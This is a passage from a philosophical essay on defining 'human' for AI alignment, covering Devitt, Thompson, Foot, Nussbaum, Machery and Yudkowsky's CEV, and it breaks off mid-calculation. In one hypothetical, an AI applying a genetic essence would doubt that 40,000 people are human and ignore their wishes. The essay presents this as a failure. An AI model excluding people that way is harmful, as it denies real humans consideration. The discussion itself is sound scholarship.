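Some of Leslie's other examples don't undermine Devitt's view. Himalayan rabbits raised in mild temperatures are white with black ears, noses and tails, while those raised in the cold grow black all over. Devitt says that one inner nature produces different results in different surroundings. Zinc, likewise, is brittle when cold and can be shaped when hot. Leslie also points out that a member of one species may share more of its genes with some member of another species than with some member of its own. Devitt replies that overall similarity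 doesn't matter, since the essence lies only in the part of the genome that causes the typical features. This reply is consistent, but it makes finding the right part more important.

### Children who differ greatly from their parents

Hull's argument from variation relied on the judgement that a mutant child belongs to its parents' species, which Devitt challenges. If offspring always belonged to their parents' species, whatever their mutations, we could trace ancestry back far enough to put every living thing in a single species. Hull himself said that at some point animals that were not horses, or were borderline cases, must have given birth to horses. Devitt concludes that ancestry can't always settle which species an organism belongs to.

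People who define species by descent can reply that a new species begins when populations separate, rather than with the birth of one unusual individual. The branching point may be blurred, but a child's genes alone can't put it outside its parents' species. On the strictest version of this view, however, a lineage that never split would remain one species however much it changed, even if it began with single-celled organisms and ended with people. Kitcher remarked that many find this "counterintuitive (even insane)".

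Devitt says that when a mutation is severe enough, the offspring doesn't belong to its parents' species. His examples are monster films and embryos so abnormal that they miscarry. In less extreme cases, there may be no fact of the matter about whether it belongs. In a footnote about laboratory fruit flies with disabled genes, he says the status of most such mutants is "simply indeterminate". This doesn't trouble him, because he thinks vagueness is everywhere. Everest is definitely a mountain, for example, even though nobody can say exactly where a mountain begins.

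He doesn't apply any of this to disabled people, and his theory doesn't require excluding them. An essence that can survive the loss of many genes could easily be present in someone with an extra chromosome or a missing limb, but the theory doesn't guarantee that it is. On his view, whether a particular child has the essence is a question for biologists, and the answer might be no, or there might be no answer.

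### What an AI could check

If biologists found such an essence, it would help an AI that had to know who is human. Devitt looks for it in the fertilised egg, so a newborn would have all of it, and a person wouldn't lose it through dementia or brain injury. These cases cause trouble for the definition "rational animal". A largely genetic essence would also exclude software.

Devitt doesn't say what the essence is. He rejects the crude idea of a single "tiger gene" and mentions clusters of genes, chromosome structure and developmental programmes as possibilities, but doesn't commit to any of them. "The wise philosophical essentialist", he writes, "leaves the details of essences to scientists". That is reasonable for a philosopher, but it means an engineer has nothing to measure yet.

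On Devitt's account, roughly, a human is an organism with the right ancestry and whatever inner property causes humans to develop as they typically do. This definition is circular because it uses the word "humans". Devitt can remove the circularity as Putnam did for water, by pointing at samples and defining the property as whatever they have inside. People did the same with gold for thousands of years before anyone knew about protons. With gold, though, pointing eventually became unnecessary because chemists found a property that every sample had and that they could test for in a new one.

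Devitt thought in 2008 that genome projects seemed to be finding such properties. He cited a 2006 newspaper report in which researchers hoped that comparing human, chimpanzee and Neanderthal DNA would show which genes "made humans human". Twenty years later geneticists have long lists of differences, but at almost any single position somebody alive probably has a different letter from the usual human one. Devitt's book also quotes the geneticist Robert Plomin, who told newspaper readers in 2018 that about 99% of our DNA is the same in all of us and that "this is what makes us human", although chimpanzees share the great majority of that 99%.

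A pattern across many genetic positions is a better candidate for the essence than any single position, since a person could lack a few and still fit. The designers would then have to decide how close a fit is close enough. Devitt would say that this vague boundary is no objection, because every view of species leaves some distant ancestors as borderline cases. But a genetic threshold could also leave living people in doubt, while a definition by descent does not, because everyone alive today has human parents.

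Suppose that an AI read every genome on Earth and reported that Devitt's property was a feature of the gene networks that build the brain, and that all but 40,000 living people had it. If the AI followed Devitt's account strictly, it would have a reason to doubt that those 40,000 were definitely human, and so to leave out their wishes. Almost anyone else would say that it had picked the wrong property, because those people were plainly human. Devitt could agree, because his essence is whatever the members really share. But then the AI would be testing the property against a list of humans it already had.

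## Defining humans by what is normal or potential for them

People who define humans by reason or speech usually have an answer for the baby who will never talk. They say that humans are talking animals and that this baby is a human whose development went wrong. They may say that she has a potential for speech that will never be realized, or that she would have talked if she had developed normally. This answer doesn't require the hidden genetic essence that Devitt expects biologists to find, and it fits how most people think about illness.

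"Potential" covers very different situations. A sleeping Frenchwoman can speak French even though she isn't doing so. A six-month-old can't speak yet, but she will if people talk to her. A baby born without most of the cerebrum will never speak, so she "could" speak only in the sense that things might have gone differently for her. We can check the first claim by waking the woman and the second by waiting, but the third depends on how different a history we are willing to imagine.

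A definition based on potential alone also includes too much. An untrained neural network could be trained to hold a fluent conversation, so a definition that required only the potential for speech would count it as human. Defenders of potential-based definitions therefore add that the potential must belong to a being's nature or kind, and they need an account of what is normal for a kind.

### "The cat has four legs"

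Devitt asked what makes the statements in wildlife documentaries true, and Michael Thompson (1995), in *The Representation of Life*, asks what kind of statements they are. A narrator says that the female bobcat gives birth to two to four cubs in spring, while the film shows one mother with three. If those cubs die of distemper, the film-maker can shoot the summer scenes with another family without deceiving anyone, because the narration is not about those particular animals.

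Thompson's simplest example is "the domestic cat has four legs". It doesn't mean that every cat has four legs, since some have three, or that most do, since a sentence of this sort can be true even when most members of the species are exceptions. For example, "the mayfly breeds shortly before it dies" is true, although most mayflies die long before they breed.

Adding "if nothing interferes" to a definition based on potential doesn't help, because what counts as interference depends on what is normal for the species. A bobcat cub grows if its mother nurses it and starves if she leaves. We count her leaving, and not her nursing, as interference only because we already know how bobcats live.

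These statements also combine in a way that statistics don't. If the cat has four legs and the cat has two eyes, then the cat has four legs and two eyes. But if 90% of people have one trait and 90% have another, it doesn't follow that 90% have both. Thompson accepts that a long enough description of a species will fit none of its members, living or dead, since "nobody's perfect". So Hull's calculation of how few people are typical is not an objection to Thompson's view.

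Thompson then offers a rule for recognising what he calls a natural defect: if the cat has four legs, and this cat doesn't, then this cat is defective in that respect. The rule gives the defender of "talking animal" most of what he wanted, because it implies that the baby without a cerebrum is missing something that a mouse isn't, although neither will ever talk. We can say this without surveying humans or imagining what might have happened to her.

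In *Apprehending Human Form* (2010), Thompson argues against "an exaggerated empiricism" about our knowledge of the human form. He thinks we know from the inside that humans have reason to be just, rather than learning it by observation, as naturalists learn about finches. He also thinks the fact that people reason this way is part of what makes the human form the one it is. This is a plausible account of how people come to take justice seriously, but it's little use to an AI, which is on the outside and would have to know whose reports from the inside to believe.

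### Ethics built on a form of life

Thompson's ideas have mattered most in ethics. The British philosopher Philippa Foot drew on them in *Natural Goodness* (2001), where she argued that vice is a natural defect in a human, as blindness is in a cat. Foot thought a person who breaks promises is defective in the same way as a wolf that eats with the pack but takes no part in the hunt, because humans depend on trusting one another's word. She didn't think every truth about a species sets a standard for its members. The blue tit has a blue patch on its head, but if the patch plays no part in the bird's life, a blue tit without one isn't defective.

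Thompson points out that Foot's conclusion doesn't follow from logic alone. Another intelligent species might reason only about how to get what its members happened to want, and someone could say the same of humans, so Foot also needs the claim that humans aren't like that.

Rosalind Hursthouse, in *On Virtue Ethics* (1999), developed the comparison with animals in more detail. She judges a social animal by how well its body, behaviour and emotions serve four ends: its own survival, the continuation of its species, its enjoyment and freedom from pain, and the good functioning of its group. She adds that humans can use reason to question any of this, so their characteristic way of living is to do what they can rightly see reason to do. She admits that many people don't live that way and calls them defective as humans. Her standard couldn't serve as a test of who is human, because those people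 would fail it, and she never proposed it as one.

The Catholic Church has applied a related view to AI, most fully in *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note by two Vatican departments on human and artificial intelligence. *Antiqua et Nova* treats reason as part of human nature "whether exercised well or poorly". It uses "rational" to cover willing, loving and desiring as well as thinking, along with the bodily functions that go with them. The note bases a person's dignity on being created in the image of God, so dignity remains intact in people who can't use their abilities, such as an unborn child, an unconscious person or an older person who is suffering. Pope Leo XIV took up the human person again in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026).

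This excludes software, whatever it can do. The Vatican holds that AI researchers judge intelligence by what a system produces, while human intelligence is a faculty of the whole person, body and soul, so a program could pass every performance test and still lack it. Reason alone was never enough to make someone human in this tradition either. Roughley notes in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that for the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, angels and God are also rational persons.

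Engineers cannot test for a soul. An unborn child shows no sign of reason, and the only observable evidence that she has a rational nature is that her parents are human.

### Whether genes have a normal outcome

Many biologists would object to the word "normal". In a 1980 paper, Sober described the "natural state model", which he traced to Aristotle. For Aristotle, a stone moves towards its natural place unless something stops it. Animals likewise tend towards the proper form of their kind, and turn out differently only when something interferes. Sober did not dismiss this kind of theory, since Newton's physics also includes a statement of what a body does when no force acts on it. But he doubted that genetics contains anything similar.

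His main evidence was the reaction norm, the range of forms that one set of genes can produce in different environments. For example, the colour of Himalayan rabbits depends on the temperature they grow up in. In the 1940s Jens Clausen, David Keck and William Hiesey cut yarrow plants into pieces and grew them at three altitudes in California. Pieces of the same plant reached very different heights, and a plant that did well at one altitude could do badly at another. Nothing in the yarrow's genes marks one of those heights as the right one. Hull made the same point about humans. He argued that genes and environment together produce a person, and that no outcome within the range should be singled out as the normal one.

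Phenylketonuria shows how awkward it can be to define what is normal for someone. A child who inherits it can't properly break down one of the components of protein. She will usually become severely intellectually disabled on an ordinary diet, but she develops much as other children do if she starts a special diet soon after birth. If "normal" means what her genes produce in the usual environment, then the disability is normal for her. Nearly everyone would call it abnormal, but they would be judging by what other children are like.

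Hull's conclusion is too strong for some traits. The human heart develops four chambers in almost any womb where a foetus can survive. Biologists call development that reaches the same result despite disturbances canalisation, and Walsh's argument about natures, which Devitt used, relies on such facts. Speech is fairly close to being canalised. Children need company to learn a language, but almost any company is enough, and deaf children whose families don't sign often invent their own gesture systems.

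Canalisation still doesn't show that every human would normally talk, because it describes what happens with the sets of genes that most people have. A baby with a damaging mutation has her own reaction norm, which may include no environment where she learns to talk. To call her silence abnormal, we have to compare her with the rest of the species, whose members vary widely in their genes. Sober argued that evolutionary biology gives no reason to treat one combination of genes as natural and the others as deviations from it.

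### How much a "would have" can change

The defender could drop the word "normal" and say that a human is a being that talks, or would have talked if things had gone differently. In reply, Hull asked how different the circumstances could be.

A child who grew up locked away from other people would have learned to talk in different surroundings. Some babies are born without most of the cerebrum because the tube that becomes the brain and spinal cord failed to close in the first four weeks of pregnancy. In a large trial reported in 1991, extra folic acid prevented about 70% of defects of this type among women who had already had an affected pregnancy. So some of these babies would have talked if their mothers had taken more folic acid.

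In other cases, imagining a person without their condition means imagining them with different genes. In a London family that geneticists call KE, about half the members across three generations have severe difficulty with speech because of one changed letter in a gene called FOXP2. People with other conditions are missing whole stretches of a chromosome. A definition that includes every human has to allow for all of these changes, and then it is hard to exclude chimpanzees, because a chimpanzee would talk too if enough of its genes were different.

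The defender can answer that the gap between a "small" genetic change and a "large" one is wide. Chimpanzees differ from us at roughly 35 million single DNA letters, while a change to one letter causes the speech disorder in the affected members of the KE family. A limit somewhere in between might separate the two in practice, but nobody knows how few of those 35 million changes would give a chimpanzee speech, and the number could be small. The bigger problem is that whoever sets the limit must already have identified some humans to measure from.

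Most defenders prefer to count only changes that would bring a being up to what is normal for its own kind. This excludes chimpanzees, since talking isn't normal for them, and includes the baby, since talking is normal for humans. But this uses the baby's kind to decide which changes count, when the changes were supposed to show what kind she belongs to.

### Defects outside evolutionary biology

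Hull and Sober both argued from evolutionary biology, which is only one of the life sciences. Physiologists and vets routinely talk about defects, and it would be strange to describe a hole between two chambers of the heart as just another point on a reaction norm. Roughley mentions philosophers who hold that ecologists and students of animal behaviour may use a concept of species that isn't purely about ancestry. If they are right, evolutionary biology alone doesn't settle which traits matter.

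The surgeon's sense of "normal" is hard to define. The philosopher Christopher Boorse proposed in 1977 that a part of the body functions normally when it makes its statistically typical contribution to survival and reproduction. This definition works for hearts, but it has the problem of counting ailments that almost everyone has, such as tooth decay in adults, as normal.

Others say that a part's function is whatever past parts of the same kind did that caused natural selection to preserve them. On this view, the heart's function is to pump blood, even if an epidemic leaves most hearts unable to do it. But a parent whose child can't learn to read reasonably thinks that something has gone wrong, even though our ancestors didn't survive by reading.

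Boorse compares each organism with a reference class, which is an age group of one sex of a species. A doctor who uses his definition has to decide that the baby is a human girl before comparing her with other human girls.

Thompson has a simpler defence against objections from evolution. His statements about cats and bobcats are "in no sense hypotheses about the past", so a theory about the past seems unable to refute them. Darwin's theory did not make a good description of how bobcats live any better or worse. The same goes for a concept of the human adopted on ethical grounds, since it contains no prediction that a biologist could test. Hull showed that biology supplies no privileged human form, but people may still have moral reasons to privilege one.

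### Nussbaum's two thresholds

The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum has been the most open about choosing a concept of the human on ethical grounds. Her list of central human capabilities includes only those she judges valuable, so it leaves out cruelty, although humans are characteristically capable of it. The list has ten entries, among them bodily health, practical reason, play, and affiliation with other people. *Beyond the Social Contract* (Nussbaum 2003) presents it as a political doctrine about what every citizen is entitled to. Under this doctrine, justice requires governments to bring everyone up to a threshold on all ten, because all ten are necessary for a life worthy of human dignity, as she argues in *Human Dignity and Political Entitlements*.

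The Hedgehog Review's *Human Dignity and Justice* (2007), a review of one of her books, uses "truly human" and "dignified" interchangeably to describe such a life. "Human" is a term of praise here. Saying that a woman whose family keeps her illiterate and shut indoors doesn't have a truly human life criticizes her society without denying that she is human.

In a 1992 essay defending what she called Aristotelian essentialism, however, Nussbaum had set two thresholds. A life below the higher one is human but not a good human life, and a life below the lower one is too impoverished to be human at all. By this standard, she wrote in a 1995 essay, some very severely damaged infants are never human, even if both their parents are. She included infants with no consciousness or thought and, more tentatively, those with no ability at all to relate to others. A child born without a cerebrum falls below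 the lower threshold. Nussbaum added that this doesn't settle what we owe such a child morally.

A commentator in the President's Council on Bioethics' *Commentary on Nussbaum, Shell, and Kass* (2008) called the results of Nussbaum's approach "repellent" and faulted it for ignoring the equality of human rights. That is unfair to her aims, since she has argued at length that people with severe mental disabilities have the same entitlements as everyone else. But her lower threshold excludes a baby whom Hull and nearly everyone else would call human, a problem that a definition by parentage avoids.

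How much this would matter to an AI depends on what the AI is built to do. Yudkowsky's procedure takes wishes as its input, and a child with no cerebrum may have none, so leaving her out might not change the result. But it would matter a good deal if the AI also had to protect humans. Leaving out the other infants is a greater worry, because a child who can't relate to anybody may still have wishes.

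Anyone applying the threshold would also have to judge from outside what is going on in someone's mind, and even specialists get this wrong. In 2024 Yelena Bodien and colleagues reported on 241 brain-injured patients who made no visible response to commands. When the researchers asked them to imagine an action such as playing tennis, or to try opening and closing a hand, brain activity showed that 60 of them were following the instruction.

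Letting ethical judgment set the threshold creates a further problem for an AI of this kind. Yudkowsky wanted to consult humanity partly so that the programmers wouldn't have to impose their own moral views on it. If they first excluded everyone below a line they had drawn on moral grounds, they would be imposing those views.

### Whose norm it is

Thompson's rule for defects begins with "this cat", so we can't use it to find out whether an animal is a cat. An animal with two legs is defective if it is a cat, but may be healthy if it is a hen. Likewise, a being that doesn't talk is missing something if it is human, but may be healthy if it is a hen, so we can't use the rule to find out whether it is human.

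Thompson seems aware of this. He imagines a creature that forms by accident and is physically identical to him, much like the atom-for-atom laboratory copy. He says we couldn't tell whether its upper limbs were weak arms, deformed legs or mutilated wings. Looking at its genes wouldn't help, because they might be defective too. The creature has no life form against which its limbs could count as normal or abnormal, and he thinks even twenty years of living wouldn't give it one.

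On Thompson's view, as on Hull's, nothing inside a body is enough to make it human. Thompson doesn't say what would be enough. Instead, he asks of a life form, "How is such a thing described?" This is a version of the description question, and he answers it well. He sets aside biologists' disputes about how to trace a species through time as a separate, empirical matter.

Aristotle didn't use the ability to reason as his test of who was human. Roughley points out that Aristotle counted slaves as human while denying that they had any capacity to deliberate. He was badly wrong about their abilities, but he evidently had some other way of knowing that they were human.

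The same thing happens in work on AI. *Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment* (Hou and Green, 2023) proposes five values for AI systems, derived from "our nature as a species": survival, sustainable existence across generations, society, education and truth. Humans need to have children, for example, or there will soon be no humans. Hou and Green add that not everybody has to, because the values apply to groups. That qualification is sensible, but it works only if a woman without children still belongs to the group, and they don't say what makes her a member.

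A norm is still useful to an AI that already knows who is human. The AI could use it to infer that a four-year-old who doesn't talk probably needs help, and that a hen that doesn't talk doesn't. But when defenders of the norm have to explain why a silent baby belongs to a talking kind in the first place, the reason they can give is that her parents belong to it.

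## The nomological account: traits most humans have because of evolution

People who say that humans walk on two legs may mean only that most humans do, without setting a standard that anyone might fail. Edouard Machery (2008), in *A Plea for Human Nature*, defends human nature in roughly this sense. He defines it as the traits that humans "tend to possess as a result of the evolution of their species". He calls the account "nomological", from the Greek word for law, because it concerns generalisations that hold for a reason.

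On the nomological account, human nature consists of the properties that most humans have because of how the species evolved. These include walking on two legs, the capacity to speak, care of children by both fathers and mothers, and fear of sudden noises. The belief that the son of a god died on a cross in Jerusalem isn't included, because most people don't hold it. Machery compares an account of human nature to a birdwatcher's field guide, which describes what robins are generally like and is still accurate if one robin has only one leg.

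Other animals can have these traits too, and many startle at sudden noises. Machines can also share them. Machery cites René Descartes as an example of the older way of thinking. Descartes argued in 1637 that no machine could give a sensible answer to whatever anyone said to it, but chatbots now do this. Anyone who defined humans by their ability to converse would have to revise the definition, but speech can stay on Machery's list because most humans still have the capacity for it as a result of evolution.

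Unlike Foot and Thompson, Machery sees no defect in a person who lacks a trait on the list. He also differs from Aristotle, who thought humans resemble one another because they share a nature. Machery thinks humans have a nature only in the sense that they resemble one another in many ways.

### How the account avoids Hull's argument

Machery accepts Hull's case against defining traits. He writes that the properties in human nature are "neither necessary nor jointly sufficient for being a human". Someone with damage to the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in fear, may not react to a sudden noise. A child who never encounters a language won't learn to speak. Both are human, and neither is a counterexample to Machery's account, because it only claims that most humans have these traits.

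Hull also rejected a looser definition, on which a being is human if it has enough of the typical traits. Some taxonomists had tried to classify organisms purely by which traits go together, and Hull thought their work showed that this method allows indefinitely many ways of dividing the same organisms into species. Machery agrees that clusters of traits can't define membership in a species, and he wasn't using them for that.

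So his account answers the description question but assumes an answer to the membership question. "Most humans can speak" is a claim about the fraction of humans who can speak, and nobody can calculate that fraction without knowing who counts as human. A surveyor who left out babies and everyone else who can't talk would find that 100% of humans speak, and nothing in her result would reveal the mistake.

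Machery's view about membership is close to Hull's. In a 2018 chapter restating his account, he distinguishes humans from other creatures "in genealogical terms", according to *Why We Disagree About Human Nature*, R. A. Goodrich's 2019 review of the book that contains the chapter.

People have wanted human nature to define humans, set them apart from other animals and show what a normal human looks like, and Machery's version does none of these things. He discusses this as the "Canada-dry" objection, after an old French advertisement for a ginger ale that looked and tasted like alcohol but wasn't. He replies that the phrase "human nature" has had other uses. Someone who says that bias against outsiders is part of human nature implies that it is common, that evolution helps to explain it, and that upbringing can't fully explain it. This is a fair answer, because people who say "that's human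 nature" about greed usually mean little more than these three things.

### Traits that half the species has

Machery excludes traits that differ between two groups, such as the sexes. If men and women evolved different psychologies of mating, neither psychology is part of human nature. Pregnancy is excluded too, even though human reproduction depends on it. "Most" must also mean more than a bare majority. Slightly more than half of living people are male, so otherwise having a Y chromosome would be part of human nature and having a womb would not.

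His original reason for the exclusion was practical. Social scientists and ordinary people pay so much attention to how people differ that a term for what people have in common is useful. He admitted in a footnote that he was strongly attracted to Paul Griffiths and Karola Stotz's alternative, which would include evolved traits that only some humans share, much as field guides usually picture both the male and the female.

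Tim Lewens, a philosopher of biology, called the practical reason weak in a 2012 paper. He also pointed out that scientists who study the evolution of behaviour count what men look for in a mate as part of human nature. Machery (2012), in *Reconceptualizing Human Nature*, conceded that the practical reason carried little weight and that the comparison with field guides had limited value. Lewens (2024), in *Why Human Nature Matters and The Quest for Human Nature*, a review of two books, objects to the comparison because a field guide lists traits that are easy to see and that tell one species from another. The ability to learn from others has had an enormous effect on human life, but it is not easy to see, and many other species have it too.

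Machery then offered a better argument. He says that if the traits of each sex belong to the nature of a species, it would be arbitrary to leave out the traits of chimpanzee populations that evolved in different parts of Africa, and then those of a single family. The list would become too long to be useful. He proposes instead that smaller groups have natures of their own. What attracts men would belong to the nature of human males, who also have the traits of humans in general.

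The list does have to stop somewhere, but it needn't stop at traits that nearly everyone has. Every human population that lasts contains both sexes, whereas no single family is found in every population. Machery anticipates this reply. He suspects that people want to include the sexes only because they associate human nature with whatever is widespread, in which case they might as well adopt his test. But a trait can be widespread because it is found in every population or because it is found in nearly every person, and he doesn't give a good reason to prefer the second sense.

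### Evolution and learning

Most people believe that water is wet. Machery doesn't count this belief as part of human nature, because people learn it by touching water. But they couldn't learn it without an evolved sense of touch. Evolution contributes in this way to every common trait, so his requirement that a trait result from evolution seems to exclude none of them.

Machery's answer relies on Mayr's distinction between structural and historical explanations. The belief that water is wet has only a structural explanation because, although people have probably held it for a very long time, it isn't a modified version of an older trait. Human shame probably did develop from an older trait. Machery cites the anthropologist Daniel Fessler for the idea that it came from an emotion already present in the last common ancestors of humans and the great apes.

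By itself, this test would also include knowledge of the rules of football, which the Football Association drew up from older games in 1863, if enough people knew them. Machery excluded such cases in 2012 by requiring an explanation that involves biological evolution and not only cultural evolution, in which customs change as people pass them on. He was willing to exclude imitation too, if the psychologist Cecilia Heyes is right about how people acquire it. Lewens reports that Heyes's own definition is broader and allows some elements of human nature to come from learning from others, if the learning is of the right sort.

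Many human traits have both a biological and a cultural history. Every known society cooks, and children learn how from adults. But humans also have smaller teeth and guts than other apes, and many researchers think this is partly because our ancestors ate softer, cooked food for a long time. In his 2012 reply, Machery recognises explanations that combine biological and cultural evolution, but he doesn't say how large the biological part has to be.

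Kim Sterelny, another philosopher of biology, sees the same mixture in the mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on human nature, he thinks rational agency depends too heavily on social support to be called genetically programmed. Stotz and Griffiths go further, writing in a chapter Goodrich quotes that "our nature is culture". Maria Kronfeldner focuses more on how researchers use the word "nature". According to Goodrich, she finds that they have consistently used it to mark out who has the expertise to study humans and to exclude other styles of inquiry.

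The distinction between evolved and learned traits is real. A newborn baby fears a sudden noise but doesn't know the offside rule. For language, reasoning and morality, though, which are among the traits people most want to know about, "evolution or learning?" is a poor question. Machery defends the distinction by saying that he wants to capture the notion of human nature that behavioural scientists use. But as Lewens noticed, some of those scientists count the traits of one sex as human nature. Machery follows their usage when it supports his second test, that a trait results from evolution, but not when it conflicts with his first, that most humans have the trait.

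Ramsey (2012), in *How Human Nature Can Inform Human Enhancement*, agrees with Lewens's criticisms of Machery. He proposes studying how traits cluster across whole lives instead of sorting them one by one. Unlike Lewens, he thinks the resulting account can help people decide whether to alter human beings.

### A list that changes

Machery's list can change because traits become more or less common. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he claims, for example, that dark skin stopped being part of human nature about 7,000 years ago, if that is when skin colour began to vary.

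The date is probably much too recent. Nicholas Crawford, Sarah Tishkoff and colleagues reported in 2017 that many of the gene variants that make skin lighter or darker are older than *Homo sapiens*, so our species may never have been all one colour. The start of variation is also the wrong moment by Machery's own standard, because most humans would still have had dark skin if one person in a thousand had light skin.

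The example is still useful because it separates the question of what humans are like from the question of who counts as human. Nobody became less human when skin colour began to vary. The sentence "dark skin is no longer part of human nature" would be monstrous if it set a condition for being human, but as Machery means it, it is a clumsy way of saying that people now come in many colours.

A description of this kind also needs to state the period it covers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that many psychological traits common today may have been rare for the first two thirds of our species' history. Most generalisations about humans are about humans now. An AI meant to serve people now can still use them, provided that someone keeps the list of traits up to date.

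### The psychological unity of humankind

Machery's definition leaves open how much humans have in common. In *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, Yudkowsky (2008) argues that humans share nearly all of their complex mental machinery. He took the idea from evolutionary psychology. The field's founders, the anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides, make the case in more detail.

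The argument starts from the fact that complex abilities depend on many genes working together. Yudkowsky imagines an ability that needs six genes, each of which one person in ten has. If people inherit them independently, the proportion with all six is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000001

or one in a million. That lucky person can't reliably pass the ability on, either. If she has one copy of each gene, a child has a one in two chance of getting any particular gene from her, and so a one in 64 chance of getting all six. Selection can do little for a combination that falls apart in the next generation. A gene that depends on another therefore has to wait until the other is common. By the time dozens of genes work together, practically everyone has them, except where a mutation has disabled the whole system.

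Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, also compare bodies to cars. A car will run with a radiator hose of any colour, but it will stop if someone significantly changes the design of almost any working part without changing the parts around it. Similarly, no two stomachs are exactly the same size or shape, but all have the same basic design and the same connections to other organs. Tooby and Cosmides expect minds to vary in the same limited way.

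They can allow for very different cultures because they distinguish innate mechanisms from the behaviour these produce. A female ant becomes a worker or a queen depending on her diet, but no diet can change her species. Similarly, the same mental mechanisms can lead to different behaviour in people who grow up in different surroundings.

Tooby and Cosmides also explain the kind of variation that impressed Hull. Parasites breed so fast that they can adapt to one person's body chemistry within her lifetime. If her children were chemically identical to her, the parasites would already be adapted to them, but sexual reproduction gives each child a new mixture of genes. Tooby and Cosmides compare people to three houses built of wood, brick and stone. Termites from the wooden house can't eat the other two, but all three have the same floor plan. On this view, the blood group differences that Hull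 discusses are like the differences in building material.

Yudkowsky concludes that Einstein's brain must have had almost the same design as anyone else's, and that "we must all be very nearly clones". He allows one exception, which is that men and women might have evolved different emotions where selection pushed the sexes in opposite directions.

The weakest step is the assumption that sexual reproduction always breaks up sets of genes. Sometimes a stretch of chromosome gets turned around, and the genes on it then pass from parent to child almost as a single unit. In the ruff, a wading bird, this happened to a stretch of more than a hundred genes and produced three kinds of male. Most defend a small territory, some court females on other males' territories, and a few look like females and mate by stealth. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that selection can preserve a variant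 that does well only while it is rare. Nobody has found anything like the ruff's system in human psychology. But Tooby and Cosmides went too far when they wrote that sets of genes that differ between individuals could not, even in principle, code for different personality strategies.

Simple changes can also spread quickly. Kaj Sotala's *The Psychological Diversity of Mankind* (2010) summarises a book by Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending, who accept that humans have had too little time since leaving Africa to evolve new complex machinery. Their example of a smaller change is the ability to digest milk in adulthood. DNA from skeletons suggests that nobody in central and northern Europe had the gene for it 7,000 years ago, but about 80% of people there have it today. The book's claims about mental differences between populations are much more speculative and are widely disputed.

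Critics in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy object that the comparison between bodies and minds uses different levels of detail. "Everyone has two lungs" is a coarse description, and its mental counterpart would be that everyone has perceptions, desires and emotions. Evolutionary psychologists often make more detailed claims, such as that people everywhere share mechanisms with particular contents, like specific tastes in mates. The argument about gene combinations supports the coarse claim well, but it doesn't support a detailed one until somebody has shown that the mechanism exists and is complex.

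The nomological account doesn't define "human". It holds that people are alike because they belong to one interbreeding population, so we have to identify that population before we can say which traits its members share.

### What such a description could do for an AI

A good description of human nature would be very useful to an AI that already knew whom to serve. It could assume that a stranger needs sleep, can be frightened and probably minds being shamed in public, then correct these guesses as it got to know her. Machery's idea that smaller groups have natures of their own suits this use well, because programmers often arrange categories so that each inherits default settings from a larger one and changes some of them. The smaller categories matter because a medical AI that knew only what men and women have in common would serve a pregnant woman badly.

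Whether a trait came from evolution or learning hardly matters for predicting what will upset or please someone. It might matter for Yudkowsky's CEV, in which the AI has to work out what people would want if they had grown up further together. Goodrich reports Machery's suggestion that traits with a long evolutionary past are likely to be insensitive to education and culture. If so, the AI could expect people to keep those traits in the extrapolation. That would be a risky assumption, because good distance vision has a very long evolutionary history, yet in some East Asian cities 80% or more of school leavers are short-sighted, apparently in large part because children spend so little time outdoors.

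Shared machinery also doesn't guarantee the agreement that CEV needs, because people with the same feelings can want incompatible things. Two sisters may both love the family farm and both want to own it. People who all feel pity, but in different amounts, can spend their lives disagreeing about prisons. Another reader of Yudkowsky's post argued that what everyone has in common can't settle a moral dispute, because nobody could hold a view contrary to human nature.

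AI researchers have mostly worked without a description of this kind. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed papers about aligning AI with human values. They started from four influential papers, collected 576 published between 2016 and 2024 that cite them, and kept the 94 in which values were a central concern. Of these, 79% neither defined nor described values, and 82% used preferences in place of values, typically choices between two answers from a model. And 87% used utility maximisation, which represents what someone wants as a single score and looks for whatever makes that score highest.

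Smart and colleagues conclude that the field combines complicated mathematics with "extremely simplistic models of human nature", much as the anthropologist David Graeber said of economics. These models assume that people are rational, have fixed preferences and measure everything on one scale. That description would fail Machery's first test, since psychologists have repeatedly found that people's choices depend on how the options are worded. But an engineer can use a simple formula without believing that it describes people, so the criticism applies more to what researchers claim for their methods than to the methods themselves. Some of the counts are also rough. Two annotators agreed about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values, which is only modestly better than chance when most answers are "no".

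Most of the papers (91%) named no particular group whose values the AI should follow, which is the finding most relevant to who counts as human. Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI were unusually frank about whose values they used when they trained GPT-3 to follow instructions in 2022. They wrote that they had aligned it to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers (about 40 contractors) and researchers, and not to "any broader notion of 'human values'".

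## Cluster accounts of human nature

A list of typical human traits could still work as a definition if a being needed only enough of them. Ludwig Wittgenstein popularised this idea in the 1950s with the example of games. Chess, football and solitaire share no single feature that makes them games, but they resemble one another in overlapping ways, like members of a family. Similarly, someone who can't talk could count as human because she walks upright, laughs, cooks and recognises faces.

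Philosophers call this a cluster definition, but other writers on human nature use the word "cluster" for quite different ideas. Richard Boyd thought that members of a species share a cluster of properties because some mechanism keeps those properties together, and that the mechanism matters more than the number of properties. Richard Samuels, who borrows from Boyd, identifies human nature with the mechanisms behind typical human psychology. Grant Ramsey identifies it with the way traits go together over people's lives. Someone could try to use a trait list or Boyd's theory to decide who is human, but Samuels and Ramsey weren't trying to decide that.

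### Having enough of the traits

Imagine a list of ten traits: walking on two legs, talking, cooking, making tools, recognising faces, playing, feeling shame, learning customs from others, planning for next week, and looking after others. The list is invented, and so are the percentages that follow. Suppose that 95% of people have each trait, and that lacking one doesn't make a person any more likely to lack another. The proportion of people who have all ten is

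0.95^10 ≈ 0.599

so a definition that required all ten would exclude about 40% of people. If eight are enough, we can add the people who lack exactly one trait (there are 10 ways to do that) and those who lack exactly two (45 ways):

0.95^10 + 10 × 0.05 × 0.95^9 + 45 × 0.05^2 × 0.95^8 ≈ 0.9885

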